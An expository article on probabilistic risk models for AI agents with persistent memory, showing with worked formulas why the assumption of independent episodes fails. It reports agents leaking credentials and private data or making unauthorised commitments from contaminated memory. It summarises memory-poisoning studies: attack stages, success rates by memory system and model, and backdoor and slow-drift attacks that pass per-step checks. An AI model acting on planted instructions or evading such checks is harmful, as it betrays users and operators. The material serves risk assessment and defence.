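# The assumption of independent episodes in risk models of AI agents with persistent memory

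## The independent-episode model and what agents carry from one episode to the next

The independent-episode assumption, common in risk estimates for AI agents, is that every task an agent does carries the same chance of harm, whatever the agent did before. An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by using tools, such as those for reading and writing files, sending messages, querying databases or running code. The assumption is often fair for an agent that starts every task from the same blank state. But many agents now keep notes, files and permissions between tasks, so an error or an attack in March can affect a task in June.

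An episode is one piece of agent work with a start and an end, such as a session or a task. Stored state is whatever an earlier episode leaves behind that a later one can use. An episode sequence is a series of successive episodes of one agent that share stored state. The independent-episode model is any risk model that relies on the premise above.

### How a risk assessment arrives at a number

A probabilistic risk model describes the ways a system could cause harm and assigns each a probability and a severity. Engineers build these models using probabilistic risk assessment, a method that gained prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme and is also standard in nuclear power. For a nuclear plant, analysts work out which sequences of events could end in core damage and estimate how likely each one is, which helps them find where an extra safeguard would help most.

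*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI. Assessors trace a pathway from a property of the system, such as a capability or a kind of access, through intermediate steps to a harm in society. They grade the harm's severity on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood on nine, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds beyond one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of grades into a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands are deliberately coarse because an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be false precision.

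Assessors estimate a scenario's likelihood by splitting it into steps. In a simplified case, they multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. Each factor is conditional on the one before, so the multiplication does not require the steps to be independent. However, the result has to hold for a stated time frame, and Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how often the opportunity for each step will arise within it. Assessors tend to use the independent-episode formula here, to get from a probability for one episode to a probability for a year of them.

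One of their own examples shows how much depends on the rule. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in the knowledge base that an agent consults. Later, during a routine query, the agent retrieves the document and forwards sensitive data to an outsider. The example is presented as a single chain of steps, but any number of episodes may separate the planting from the retrieval, and once the system has ingested the document, every query is another chance for the agent to find it. An operator would most like to know whether the document is already there, and a single probability for the whole pathway hides this.

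Wisakanto and colleagues warn that mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure, is insufficient for AI because the ways a system can fail change over time. They attribute this to fine-tuning, new releases and, in advanced cases, the system rewriting itself. Stored state is a more ordinary cause, and it can change how a system fails without any change to the model.

### The formula for independent episodes

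Let p be the probability that one episode causes harm. The episode then passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the episodes are independent, the probability that all n of them pass without harm is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so

P(at least one harm in n episodes) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. With 100 episodes the chance is 9.5%, and with 5,000 it is above 99%. At 1,000 episodes the expected number of harms is one, but about 37% of such runs would contain none. For small p the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−np), which depends only on the product np. Ten times as many episodes at a tenth of the risk per episode therefore give almost the same chance of harm.

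The same formula can be used to bound an agent's harm rate when testing finds no harm. If the agent causes harm with probability p in each test, it completes n tests without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Under this "rule of three", zero harms in n tests bound the rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred tests without harm support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and three thousand support a claim that it is below 0.1%.

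After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.003, and an agent with that rate would still have a 95% chance of causing harm at least once in its next 1,000 episodes. The rule also covers only episodes of the kind the tester ran, which is an important limitation if every test began with an empty memory.

### Where the assumption enters

Benchmark designers make the assumption openly. *τ-bench* (2024), which tests how agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, introduced a reliability measure called pass^k, the chance that k independent and identically distributed trials of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The user's request and the database transitions stay the same from trial to trial, and only the random sampling of the messages varies. Testers run a task several times and estimate its pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. With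 six successes in eight trials, for instance, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is about 54%.

*CAST* (August 2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, counts seven tools in the retail part of the benchmark that let the agent change the shop's records. For the trials to be independent, an order that the agent cancels in one trial must be restored before the next. Papers from 2026 still use independent trials. *CAST* reports pass^k over independently sampled runs, and *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing the chance that three independent trials all succeed by the success rate of single trials.

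Independence can easily fail even without memory. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks and on all eight attempts at 25% of the tasks. If every attempt at every task independently had a 61% chance of success, eight successes in a row would occur about 2% of the time. The gap probably arises because the model solves some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever. Outcomes are independent only for a given task, so an observer who sees seven successes without knowing the task has good reason to expect an eighth. A hidden condition of an agent's memory can make outcomes correlated in much the same way, but that condition can change partway through the sequence.

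Confidence intervals for benchmark scores also depend on independence between tasks. The usual standard error of a success rate s over n tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n). For a success rate of 61% on the 115 retail tasks, with one attempt each, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points and the 95% interval is 52% to 70%. If an agent carried notes from task to task, a good or bad note early on could push many later results in the same direction, which would make the interval too narrow.

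Within a single episode, risk models assume independence when they multiply the reliabilities of the steps. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper on software engineering with agents, gives the standard example of an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.95 and so completes twenty steps in a row with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Alenezi calls the independence assumption optimistic, which is correct if one mistake pushes the success rate of later steps below 95%. But if each step keeps its overall success rate of 95% and failures tend to occur together, the chance of a faultless run is higher than 36%, and it reaches 95% if all twenty steps succeed or fail as one. An assessor therefore has to work out from the mechanism of dependence whether the formula's answer is too high or too low.

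Risk formulas for deployed systems have a similar gap. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) write the expected loss per decision as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm at the given level of automation, times the average severity of the harm. The formula has no term for earlier decisions. Their main case is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 after a configuration error in new software reactivated dormant legacy code. Srivastava and Sah set the loss equal to the failure probability times 0.9 times a maximum exposure of $500 million, and solve for a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment.

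A single actual loss cannot really yield a probability, so the 0.98 deserves little weight. The case is more useful for showing that the formula omits what is already in the system. The old code sat unused until a later change activated it, and the risk of any new deployment depended on whether that code was still there.

The independent-episode model still describes an agent well if each episode starts with a fresh context (the text the model has in view), shares no files or accounts with earlier episodes, and involves a task drawn independently of the others. The condition on tasks is easy to overlook. An attacker who has found a trick that works will send it again, and harms will then cluster even though the agent keeps nothing. A change in p, the risk per episode, is a milder problem. Alenezi points out that a provider may update the model underneath an agent. The risk then shifts, but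 the episodes can stay independent, and the assessor only has to multiply unequal factors, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on, instead of raising 1 − p to a power.

### What survives the end of an episode

In *Always-On Agents*, a survey that draws on 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe the reset between tasks as "convenient precisely because it makes the past irrelevant". A designer can then reason about one episode at a time and consider the agent in order if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. They study agents for which this reasoning fails. They call an agent always-on if its behaviour depends on state that it accumulated before the current prompt or task. To qualify, the agent must keep a persistent identity across sessions or restarts, own durable state that it can change, and be able to use that state in later actions.

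An agent is always-on if it keeps what it writes in one episode for use in later ones, however long it runs. This includes an agent that runs once a day and reads its old notes, a coding agent that records a project's conventions, and a chatbot with saved memories. It excludes an agent that runs without pause but clears everything between requests, a model that answers questions about a very long document, and a model that looks things up in a fixed library it never writes to.

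Such agents keep more than memory in the everyday sense. The table condenses the inventory by Ding and colleagues and pairs each kind of stored state with a way it can raise the risk of a later episode.

| Stored state | What it contains | How it can cause trouble later |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past episodes | Conversation turns, tool calls and their outputs | Private or misleading content resurfaces |
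| Facts and preferences | What the agent has noted about users, projects and accounts | The note is out of date, or a preference spreads to actions the user never meant |
| Skills | Plans and scripts saved after a success | The agent replays a poisoned script, or a sound one where it no longer fits |
| Task ledgers | Open tasks, deadlines, half-finished operations | The agent resumes a task that the user has cancelled |
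| Standing conditions for acting unprompted | Scheduled actions, rules for when to step in | The action fires after the permission for it has lapsed |
| Shared state | Team threads and workspaces that several agents or users can write to | One party's bad entry misleads another |
| Permissions | Consent, access rights, roles | A permission for one purpose comes to cover another |
| Credentials | Access tokens, device grants | A token outlives the consent behind it |

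Ding and colleagues sort these into two layers. The upper six rows are objects that the agent carries forward. Permissions and credentials, along with records of where an item came from and when it expires, belong to what they call the governance envelope, which determines whether an object may influence an action at all. Research attention is uneven across the layers. Only 72 of the 435 works discuss what authorises a piece of state to affect an action, fewer than for any other property the survey tracks. This is a problem for risk assessors because a stale access token lets the agent act, rather than only producing a wrong answer as a stale fact might.

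The survey's remaining layer lies outside the agent. It consists of effects in the world, such as payments, sent messages, deleted files and new database records, which Ding and colleagues explicitly distinguish from internal state. Often nobody can undo these effects, and wiping the agent's memory does not reverse a payment.

An effect matters for later risk only if a later episode can encounter it. A completed payment may be harmful without making the next episode more dangerous. But the next episode may read a file that the agent saved to a shared folder, or rely on an access rule that the agent loosened on a server. Such files and rules are stored state by the definition used here, even though they sit outside the agent, so an inventory that covers only the memory module will miss them.

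Contaminated state is stored state that makes harm more likely in later episodes, whether it got there by accident or by attack. Its trigger is the later task or input that brings it into use, and its dormancy is the time between its writing and its first harmful use. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that memory can become "silently authoritative", meaning that an agent treats a passing remark from an old session as established knowledge. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new measurements, but it draws on earlier studies in which researchers poisoned an agent's memory or extracted private data from it. Checks on single turns can miss the problem because the current prompt is harmless and the fault is in a record from an earlier episode.

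### Hazard, Markov property and renewal point

The hazard of an episode is the probability that it causes harm, given that no earlier episode has. If the first episode has hazard h₁, the second h₂, and so on, the probability of at least one harm in n episodes is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). This formula follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any agent, with or without memory. The independent-episode model also assumes that every episode has the same hazard, p.

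An invented example shows what that claim can leave out. An agent's memory is either clean or contaminated. In each episode, a clean memory becomes contaminated with probability 0.0001, and a contaminated one becomes clean with probability 0.01. Episodes with contaminated memory cause harm with probability 0.1, and those with clean memory never do. In the long run, about 1% of episodes have contaminated memory, so the average risk is about 0.001 per episode, the figure used to get 63% above. But given the state of the agent's memory, the risk in any single episode is either zero or 0.1, never 0.001.

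A process has the Markov property if its next state depends only on its present state. The invented agent has this property, so once its memory is contaminated, the chance of clearing it is the same after one episode as after fifty. Whether real agents have it depends largely on how much detail the modeller includes in the state.

A renewal point is a moment when a process starts afresh, with the same statistical behavior it had at the beginning. The independent-episode model treats every boundary between episodes as a renewal point. Deleting an agent's stored memory creates a renewal point only if nothing relevant survives elsewhere, such as a valid access token or an altered file.

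Markov chains, hidden-state models and renewal models each relax the assumption of a constant hazard differently, and each requires parameters that the independent model does not. Which of them could replace the independent model for a given agent, with few enough parameters for an operator to estimate from the available tests and logs?

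## Evidence that earlier episodes change later risk

Under the independent-episode model, the chance of harm on a given task should not depend on the agent's earlier episodes. Several teams published experiments in 2026 that gave agents the same task after different histories, and the chance of harm usually changed with the history. In some experiments, the agent's memory filled up with ordinary work. In others, the researchers planted an instruction in one episode and recorded what the agent did in later ones.

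### Harm without an attacker

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "temporal memory contamination" with the example of an office assistant at a medical practice. The assistant keeps notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and copies details from them into its reply. Nobody attacks the assistant, and no single memory operation fails. The harm becomes possible because the assistant has accumulated private details that an innocent question can bring up.

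Such an effect is hard to measure because an agent's work changes over time along with its memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues demonstrate this using a real mailbox from Enron, the American energy company. They gave its 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, to one agent with memory and one without, and counted replies that leaked private information, made unauthorised commitments or gave harmful guidance. These violations mounted for both agents because the company was nearing collapse and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. An operator who had only the log of the agent with memory might have blamed memory for the whole trend.

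Their main experiment therefore holds the tasks fixed. At checkpoints 200 interactions apart, they reset the agent, replay a stream of interactions up to that point to fill its memory, and then give it the same 40 requests, or probes. The agent can read its memory during a probe but cannot write to it, so no probe affects the next. They also give each probe to the same model with the same settings but no memory. A violation counts as memory-induced only if an automated judge flags the reply with memory but not the one without, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.

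The researchers tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office. In designs that search a long history by meaning, the rate of memory-induced violations rose as the history grew, reaching about 0.3 to 0.5 on the synthetic streams. With a short-term memory that favours recent items, the rate stayed flat, often at 0.1 to 0.2. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but also rose, and the designs ranked in the same order.

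Designs that retrieve summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieve the original text. In one example, an agent processed two authorised emails that promised severance pay of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. Its memory summarised these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested whether the order of events matters. They shuffled the history in blocks of 50 interactions, and then shuffled every interaction individually. Rates still trended upward after both shuffles, although they were much lower after the full shuffle in one design, which arranges memories in a tree. For most designs, then, the risk depends mainly on what has accumulated and much less on its order. This makes modelling easier, because a state that describes the contents of memory is much simpler than one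 that records the whole history.

A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms on which an agent works inside the user's computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. In each of 20 probes, the memory held a workflow note that the agent had written, and following the note uncritically would expose credentials. The note stayed the same while the harmless, unrelated developer conversation around it grew from zero to 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The credentials had unique values, so a text search could detect a leak without a judge.

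Leaks became more frequent with more memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw (two leaks in 20 probes) but reached 0.30 on SecLaw (six in 20). With so few probes, comparisons between individual models are rough. No agent flagged the unsafe step. The seven combinations shared the same probes and filler text, so their results are not fully independent. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that safety instructions lose influence as the surrounding text grows, and that routine talk about configuration makes credentials seem ordinary, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

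None of these rates estimates how often deployed agents cause harm. For the office assistants, the researchers chose harmless requests on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run. This makes an effect easier to see but inflates the rates. A random sample of requests showed the same trend with lower rates.

The judge's errors inflate the reported rates further. When a human checked 855 pairs of replies, they agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had labelled memory-induced, so the true rates may be about half of those reported. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise the whole curve without creating a trend. Their argument is not fully convincing, because the judge wrongly flagged about 17% of safe replies from agents with memory but only 5% of those from agents without it. If its errors depend on whether an agent has memory, they may also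 depend on how much memory it has. The experiment with text files is better evidence that risk rises, because it needed no judge.

The invented example from the previous section gives memory only two states, but the measured risk rises gradually and varies with the request. A two-state model can only approximate this, and it approximates slow accumulation less well than it does the effect of a single bad record.

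The memory's condition can also be partly observed. A memory-induced violation occurs only after the agent retrieves an unsuitable item, so a monitor can check the retrieved items before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97% of violations on the medical stream and 98% on the registrar's stream. Judging from its overall scores, roughly half of its alarms were false.

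### Memory that ages

Memory can also become less reliable without any private or misleading content in it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, ran more than 400 simulated deployments of 50 to 200 sessions each, across six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models. At intervals they asked the agent about facts from earlier sessions and scored the answers by fixed rules. Accuracy generally fell over time, even though the weights of the underlying models stayed the same. They distinguish four mechanisms:

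- Compression: the system has to decide what to keep before it knows what later tasks will need, so summaries lose details that turn out to matter.
- Interference: the right fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out. An assistant with several clients may retrieve the wrong client's budget.
- Revision: a fact changes and the agent keeps using the old version. Values that depend on a series of updates, such as how often something changed, are especially fragile, even when the agent has the full history in view.
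- Maintenance: an operator does something to the agent, such as replacing the model that manages its memory, and the agent loses facts that it had kept until then.

Compression and interference get worse as memory grows, while revision and maintenance problems follow particular events, so a risk model would have to treat them differently. An operator knows the date of a model replacement and can allow for a jump in risk on that day, but gradual loss has no specific date to plan for. The effect of an event also depends on the memory design: replacing the model damaged memories that a model continually rewrites, but barely affected stores that the agent searches.

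Zhu and colleagues measured wrong answers rather than harm, but compression becomes a safety problem when the lost detail is a restriction. Suppose a user tells an agent, early in a long project, to ask before deleting anything. Later the system condenses that conversation into a summary, which has limited space for both the instruction and facts about the project. If the summary omits the instruction, the agent keeps working normally but no longer asks. The benchmark's questions concern facts and values, so the results make this kind of loss plausible but don't show how often it affects safety instructions.

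This kind of omission counts as contaminated state, but an operator who searched the memory for suspicious records would find nothing, because it contains no bad entry.

Wrong answers that look the same can also have different causes. To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues replace the agent's retrieval with perfect retrieval and check whether the answer improves. They then supply the right passages from the original history, which also bypasses what the agent wrote to memory. If the answer is still wrong, the agent had the information it needed but used it badly.

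### Four stages between a planted record and a harm

The same division into stages helps to explain attacks in which an agent reads a planted document in one episode and causes harm in another. Four things have to happen. The agent must write the content to memory. The memory must retain it, which means that nothing deletes it, overwrites it or summarises it away before the later episode. The agent must then retrieve it for the later task, and finally use it. For one particular later episode,

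P(harm) = P(written) × P(retained, if written) × P(retrieved, if retained) × P(used, if retrieved).

The factors are conditional, as in the scenario estimates described earlier. Writing happens once, in the first episode, while retrieval and use can happen in any later task. Most studies report rates for writing, retrieval and use, and count a lost record as a retrieval failure.

Rates from separate experiments cannot be safely combined, and an assessor who took the highest rate for each stage of an attack from a different study would overstate the risk. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged results over four known attacks and four memory systems. When they put the planted text directly in the memory store, agents retrieved it 93.1% of the time. After the memory system had processed the text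 in its usual way, retrieval fell to 77.9%. Changes that made the text easier to retrieve also reduced the rate at which it was written to memory, from 59.4% to 47.3%.

Operators cannot always recognise a dangerous record when the agent writes it. Gao (2026) found in *MemPoison* that some records look harmless at that point and cause harm only when the agent retrieves them together with others, or when a particular trigger arrives. Filters that examine each new record on its own let these through. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which content gets into an agent's memory, so operators also have several entry points to guard.

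### Rates for each stage

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, tracked planted instructions through five memory systems. Their benchmark consists of 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. In the standard set-up, the attacker plants the instruction in the result of one tool call in the first task and does nothing more. Every task starts with a fresh context window, so the instruction can affect later tasks only through memory. The attacker's aims include an unauthorised bank transfer and a recommendation for a particular hotel.

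The table shows the results for the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of work, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a simple planted instruction.

| Memory system | Instruction written | Retrieved in later tasks | Used, once retrieved | Later tasks with harm | Sequences with any later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
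| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |

The retrieval column counts instructions that never got into memory as not retrieved, so the share of later tasks with harm is the product of the two columns before it. Four systems nearly always stored the instruction. Mem0 often left it out, which may be because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session. Graphiti stored the instruction almost every time, but the short facts it returns about how things are related frequently omitted it. Someone inspecting Graphiti's store would find contamination in nearly every sequence, though only a quarter of the sequences led to harm.

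The last two columns contradict the independent-episode model. With Letta, 15% of later tasks caused harm. If harm had occurred independently across tasks, about 65% of sequences of these lengths would have included at least one harmful task. Only 17% did, and those averaged about seven harmful tasks each. Some of this clustering may come from differences between the kinds of work, but a single harm rate per task does not fit these results.

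Yang and colleagues then tuned the wording of the instruction to each memory system, and harm in later tasks rose to between 9% and 46%, depending on the system. In the task where the agent first encountered the instruction, the rate was between 4% and 26%. This was lower than the later rate in all five systems, so a test that stopped after the first task would have underestimated the attack. With Letta and the same tuned wording, harm in later tasks also varied by model, from 5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 46% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

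The subject of the later task makes an even larger difference. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about the user, then compared later tasks on subjects related to those memories with tasks on unrelated subjects. Some memories were meant to change what an assistant says, and others what an agent does with its tools. The ranges below cover six models.

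| Aim of the planted memory | Later task | Retrieved | Used, once retrieved | All stages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the assistant says | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41–74% |
| Change what the assistant says | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1% |
| Change what the agent does | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3–66% |
| Change what the agent does | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5% |

The wide range for actions on related tasks comes mostly from differences in how often models store planted memories. Among models that manage their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of the planted memories about actions, while GPT-5.4 stored 97%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still acted on such a memory in 60% of related tasks once it had retrieved it, so resistance at one stage is weak evidence of resistance at the next.

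These figures can be used to estimate the risk per episode for a given mix of work. For GPT-5.4 and memories about actions, the chance of retrieval and use is about 81% in a related task (98% times 83%) and about 2% in an unrelated one. If one later task in twenty is related, the average is about 6% per task. An agent with the same model and contaminated memory that does the same kind of work every day would have a much higher average.

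Other studies report similarly high success rates for planting content in memory. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five agents and four models. On average, they got planted content into memory about 98% of the time, and it affected later behaviour about 60% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which studies agents that handle health records, cites an earlier attack that planted content more than 95% of the time through ordinary user queries.

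These figures are for text that researchers designed to be stored, usually by agents with little protection, and defences can lower them considerably. Torres and colleagues sharply reduced the success of their own attack by restricting what the agent saves and screening what it retrieves. Pulipaka and colleagues found a set of protective instructions that reduced the storage rate to about 6% or less in all six models. But when they adapted the attack to the defence, the rate returned to 65% for one model, Kimi K2.6. The probability of storage therefore depends on the attacker's effort as well as the agent, so an estimate based on last year's attacks may be too low for this year's.

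The rates also apply only when the agent encounters the planted text. To get the probability of contamination per episode, an assessor has to multiply them by the chance of an encounter. The invented example's figure of 0.0001 would result if the agent encountered planted text in one episode in 2,000 and stored it one time in five.

### How long the effect lasts

Some of Yang and colleagues' sequences mix all four kinds of work and run for up to 60 tasks. In four of the five memory systems, harm became less frequent as more tasks passed after the instruction was planted. With Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks even when more than 30 tasks had passed, and the agent still retrieved the instruction more than half the time. Letta keeps a block of core memory that the agent sees in every session, so the agent sees an instruction stored there without a search having to return it. Whether contamination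 fades or persists undiminished can therefore depend on the memory design, which affects how to model dormancy.

A large store of harmless memories weakened the attack. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, agents in every system retrieved the planted instruction less often, and Letta produced no later harm. With Memora, only 5% of later tasks caused harm, but 45% of the runs still included at least one such task. Accumulation can evidently lower risk as well as raise it. Here, the harmless memories competed with the planted instruction for retrieval, whereas in the experiments without an attacker, a larger memory gave agents more unsuitable material to retrieve.

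The timing of the attack mattered for a similar reason. Moving the tuned instruction from the first task to halfway through the sequence reduced the share of later tasks with harm from 46% to 7% under Letta, but raised it slightly under Mem0, from 21% to 25%. Testers who always plant the instruction in an empty memory would get a poor estimate of risk for an agent that has been working for months.

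Planted instructions also spread, because an agent that acts on one may record what it did, and that record can pass the instruction to later sessions. With the simple instruction, 18% to 40% of the tasks in which an agent retrieved planted content involved entries that the system had created or rewritten after the original session. Deleting only the original record would have left those entries in place.

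Another study examined when attacks become visible by simulating 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory, using chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. One of the researchers writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* that some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour through much of an interaction. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared late in the sequence. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) says the study was published in IEEE Access, and notes that a constructed set of attacks cannot show how common they are in practice. The study provides evidence that an attack's effects can be delayed, but not the distribution of delay lengths that a risk model would need.

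### Evidence from products in use

Researchers have also contaminated the memory of commercial products. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a method of compromising the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cisco's researchers disclosed the weakness, which has since been fixed. Habler uses the case to show how one poisoned memory object can spread across sessions, users and subordinate agents. *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* describes a separate demonstration in which the security group Unit 42 altered the session summaries of an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service so that malicious instructions carried over into later sessions.

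Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 of their attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The result shows that the weakness exists outside the laboratory. However, the 96% rate for ChatGPT and Claude is not a success rate for attacks in general, because the test used only attacks that had already succeeded in the team's experiments and checked only whether the assistant stored the memory.

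Memory manipulation shows signs of attracting commercial and criminal interest. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on manipulating AI memory for profit ("AI Recommendation Poisoning") and a report by the security company Socket on software packages that steal cryptocurrency. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a warning from the security company Forcepoint that hidden text on a web page can become a "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later. According to the article, some of the headline success rates come from idealised conditions.

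A disclosed weakness or a known campaign shows that contamination is possible, but estimating its frequency for a risk model requires counts of both the incidents and the episodes in which agents were exposed. Operators are also least likely to trace an incident to the session that caused it when the incident happens long afterward. Until better counts exist, the probability of contamination per episode is likely to be the least reliable number in any such model.

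### A worked example

Suppose an agent reads a planted document that contains an instruction in one episode. The agent writes the instruction to memory with probability 0.2, and once written, it stays there with probability 0.5. If it stays, the agent has a 0.05 chance of retrieving it and acting on it in each later episode, independently of the others. These numbers are invented, but 0.05 is close to the 6% calculated above for GPT-5.4.

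The chance of harm in the very next episode is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The chance of at least one harm within 50 later episodes is

0.2 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 0.092,

or about 9%. A test that covers only the session in which the agent reads the document finds no harm, however often the tester repeats it, because in this example the harm never occurs in that session.

If the instruction survives in memory, the first harm comes after 20 episodes on average, and in about 8% of cases no harm has occurred after 50. Over a long period, a defence that halves the probability of writing reduces risk more than one that halves the chance of retrieval and use in each episode. The first lowers the chance of harm within 50 episodes from 9.2% to 4.6%. The second lowers it only to 7.2%, because the instruction stays in memory and has many more opportunities to cause harm.

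Testing the next episode as well would reveal the 0.5%, but the independent-episode formula would then overestimate the risk instead of underestimating it. For 50 episodes, it gives 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%, more than twice the correct figure. The formula treats every episode as a new chance for the agent to be contaminated, but in this example the agent could be contaminated only at the start.

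## How persistence changes the probability, number and clustering of harms

Assessors who apply the independent-episode formula to an agent with memory may measure the hazard when the memory is empty and use it for an agent whose memory has filled up, which usually makes the estimated risk too low. They may also have the right average rate but treat episodes as independent when harms come in groups. In that case, they usually overestimate the chance of at least one harm and greatly underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes.

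### When memory fills and the hazard rises

Suppose testers measure a hazard of 0.001 on a new agent, and the hazard then rises in a straight line to 0.005 over 1,000 episodes. With the tested hazard, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one harm. The correct figure comes from multiplying the 1,000 different chances of passing without harm:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h₁₀₀₀) ≈ 1 − e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀₀₀)) = 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%.

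If the hazard rises in a straight line from 0.001 to 0.005 over 1,000 episodes, it averages 0.003 and adds up to 3, which gives a 95% chance of at least one harm. When hazards are small, this chance depends only on their sum, so a single jump from 0.001 to 0.005 halfway through would give the same 95%. With the straight-line rise, the chance of harm is 63% in the first 500 episodes and, if the agent has caused none by then, 86% in the next 500. Extending an early test to 100 episodes barely improves the estimate, because the hazard averages only 0.0012 over those episodes, which extrapolates to 70% over 1,000.

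The straight line is hypothetical, but the rates that Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured also rose for most memory designs. They rose most steeply in the medical stream, whose 13 overlapping patient stories contained many similar people. An assessor therefore needs to measure the hazard at several memory sizes, for the memory design and kind of work being assessed.

Published evaluations rarely report enough to show how risk changes from one attempt to the next. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models an agent that makes repeated attempts at one task, with a risk that can change between attempts. An evaluator who measures the rate of harm at only one limit on the number of attempts cannot work out the risk of each attempt. Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026, and none reported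 everything needed to estimate the full model. Similarly, a test that reports only one total for a long sequence of episodes does not show the risk of each episode.

### The running example in full

The invented agent from the first section shows what happens when the average rate is right but the episodes are dependent. At the end of each episode, clean memory becomes contaminated with probability 0.0001, and contaminated memory clears with probability 0.01. Only episodes that run with contaminated memory can cause harm, and each does so with probability 0.1.

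Contamination therefore lasts 100 episodes on average, and clean periods last 10,000. In the long run, the agent is contaminated in 100 of every 10,100 episodes, or 0.99%, so its average rate of harm is 0.00099 per episode. At this rate, the independent-episode formula gives a 63% chance of at least one harm in 1,000 episodes.

The correct chance is about 9.5%. To see why, start with an agent whose memory has just become contaminated. In each episode it causes harm with probability 0.1, or it causes no harm and its memory clears, with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Otherwise it goes on to the next episode still contaminated. The chance that harm comes before clearing is

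0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 0.917.

Bouke uses the same ratio for an agent that may either exceed its limits or stop safely. With unlimited attempts and constant risks, the chance that the agent exceeds its limits is the risk of exceeding them divided by the combined risk of all events that could end the task.

If the memory is clean at the start of the 1,000 episodes, each episode begins a contamination that will lead to harm with probability 0.0001 × 0.917 = 0.0000917. The first harm follows about nine episodes later on average, so contamination that begins in the last few episodes is usually too late to matter, and about 991 episodes count:

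1 − (1 − 0.0000917)^991 ≈ 8.7%.

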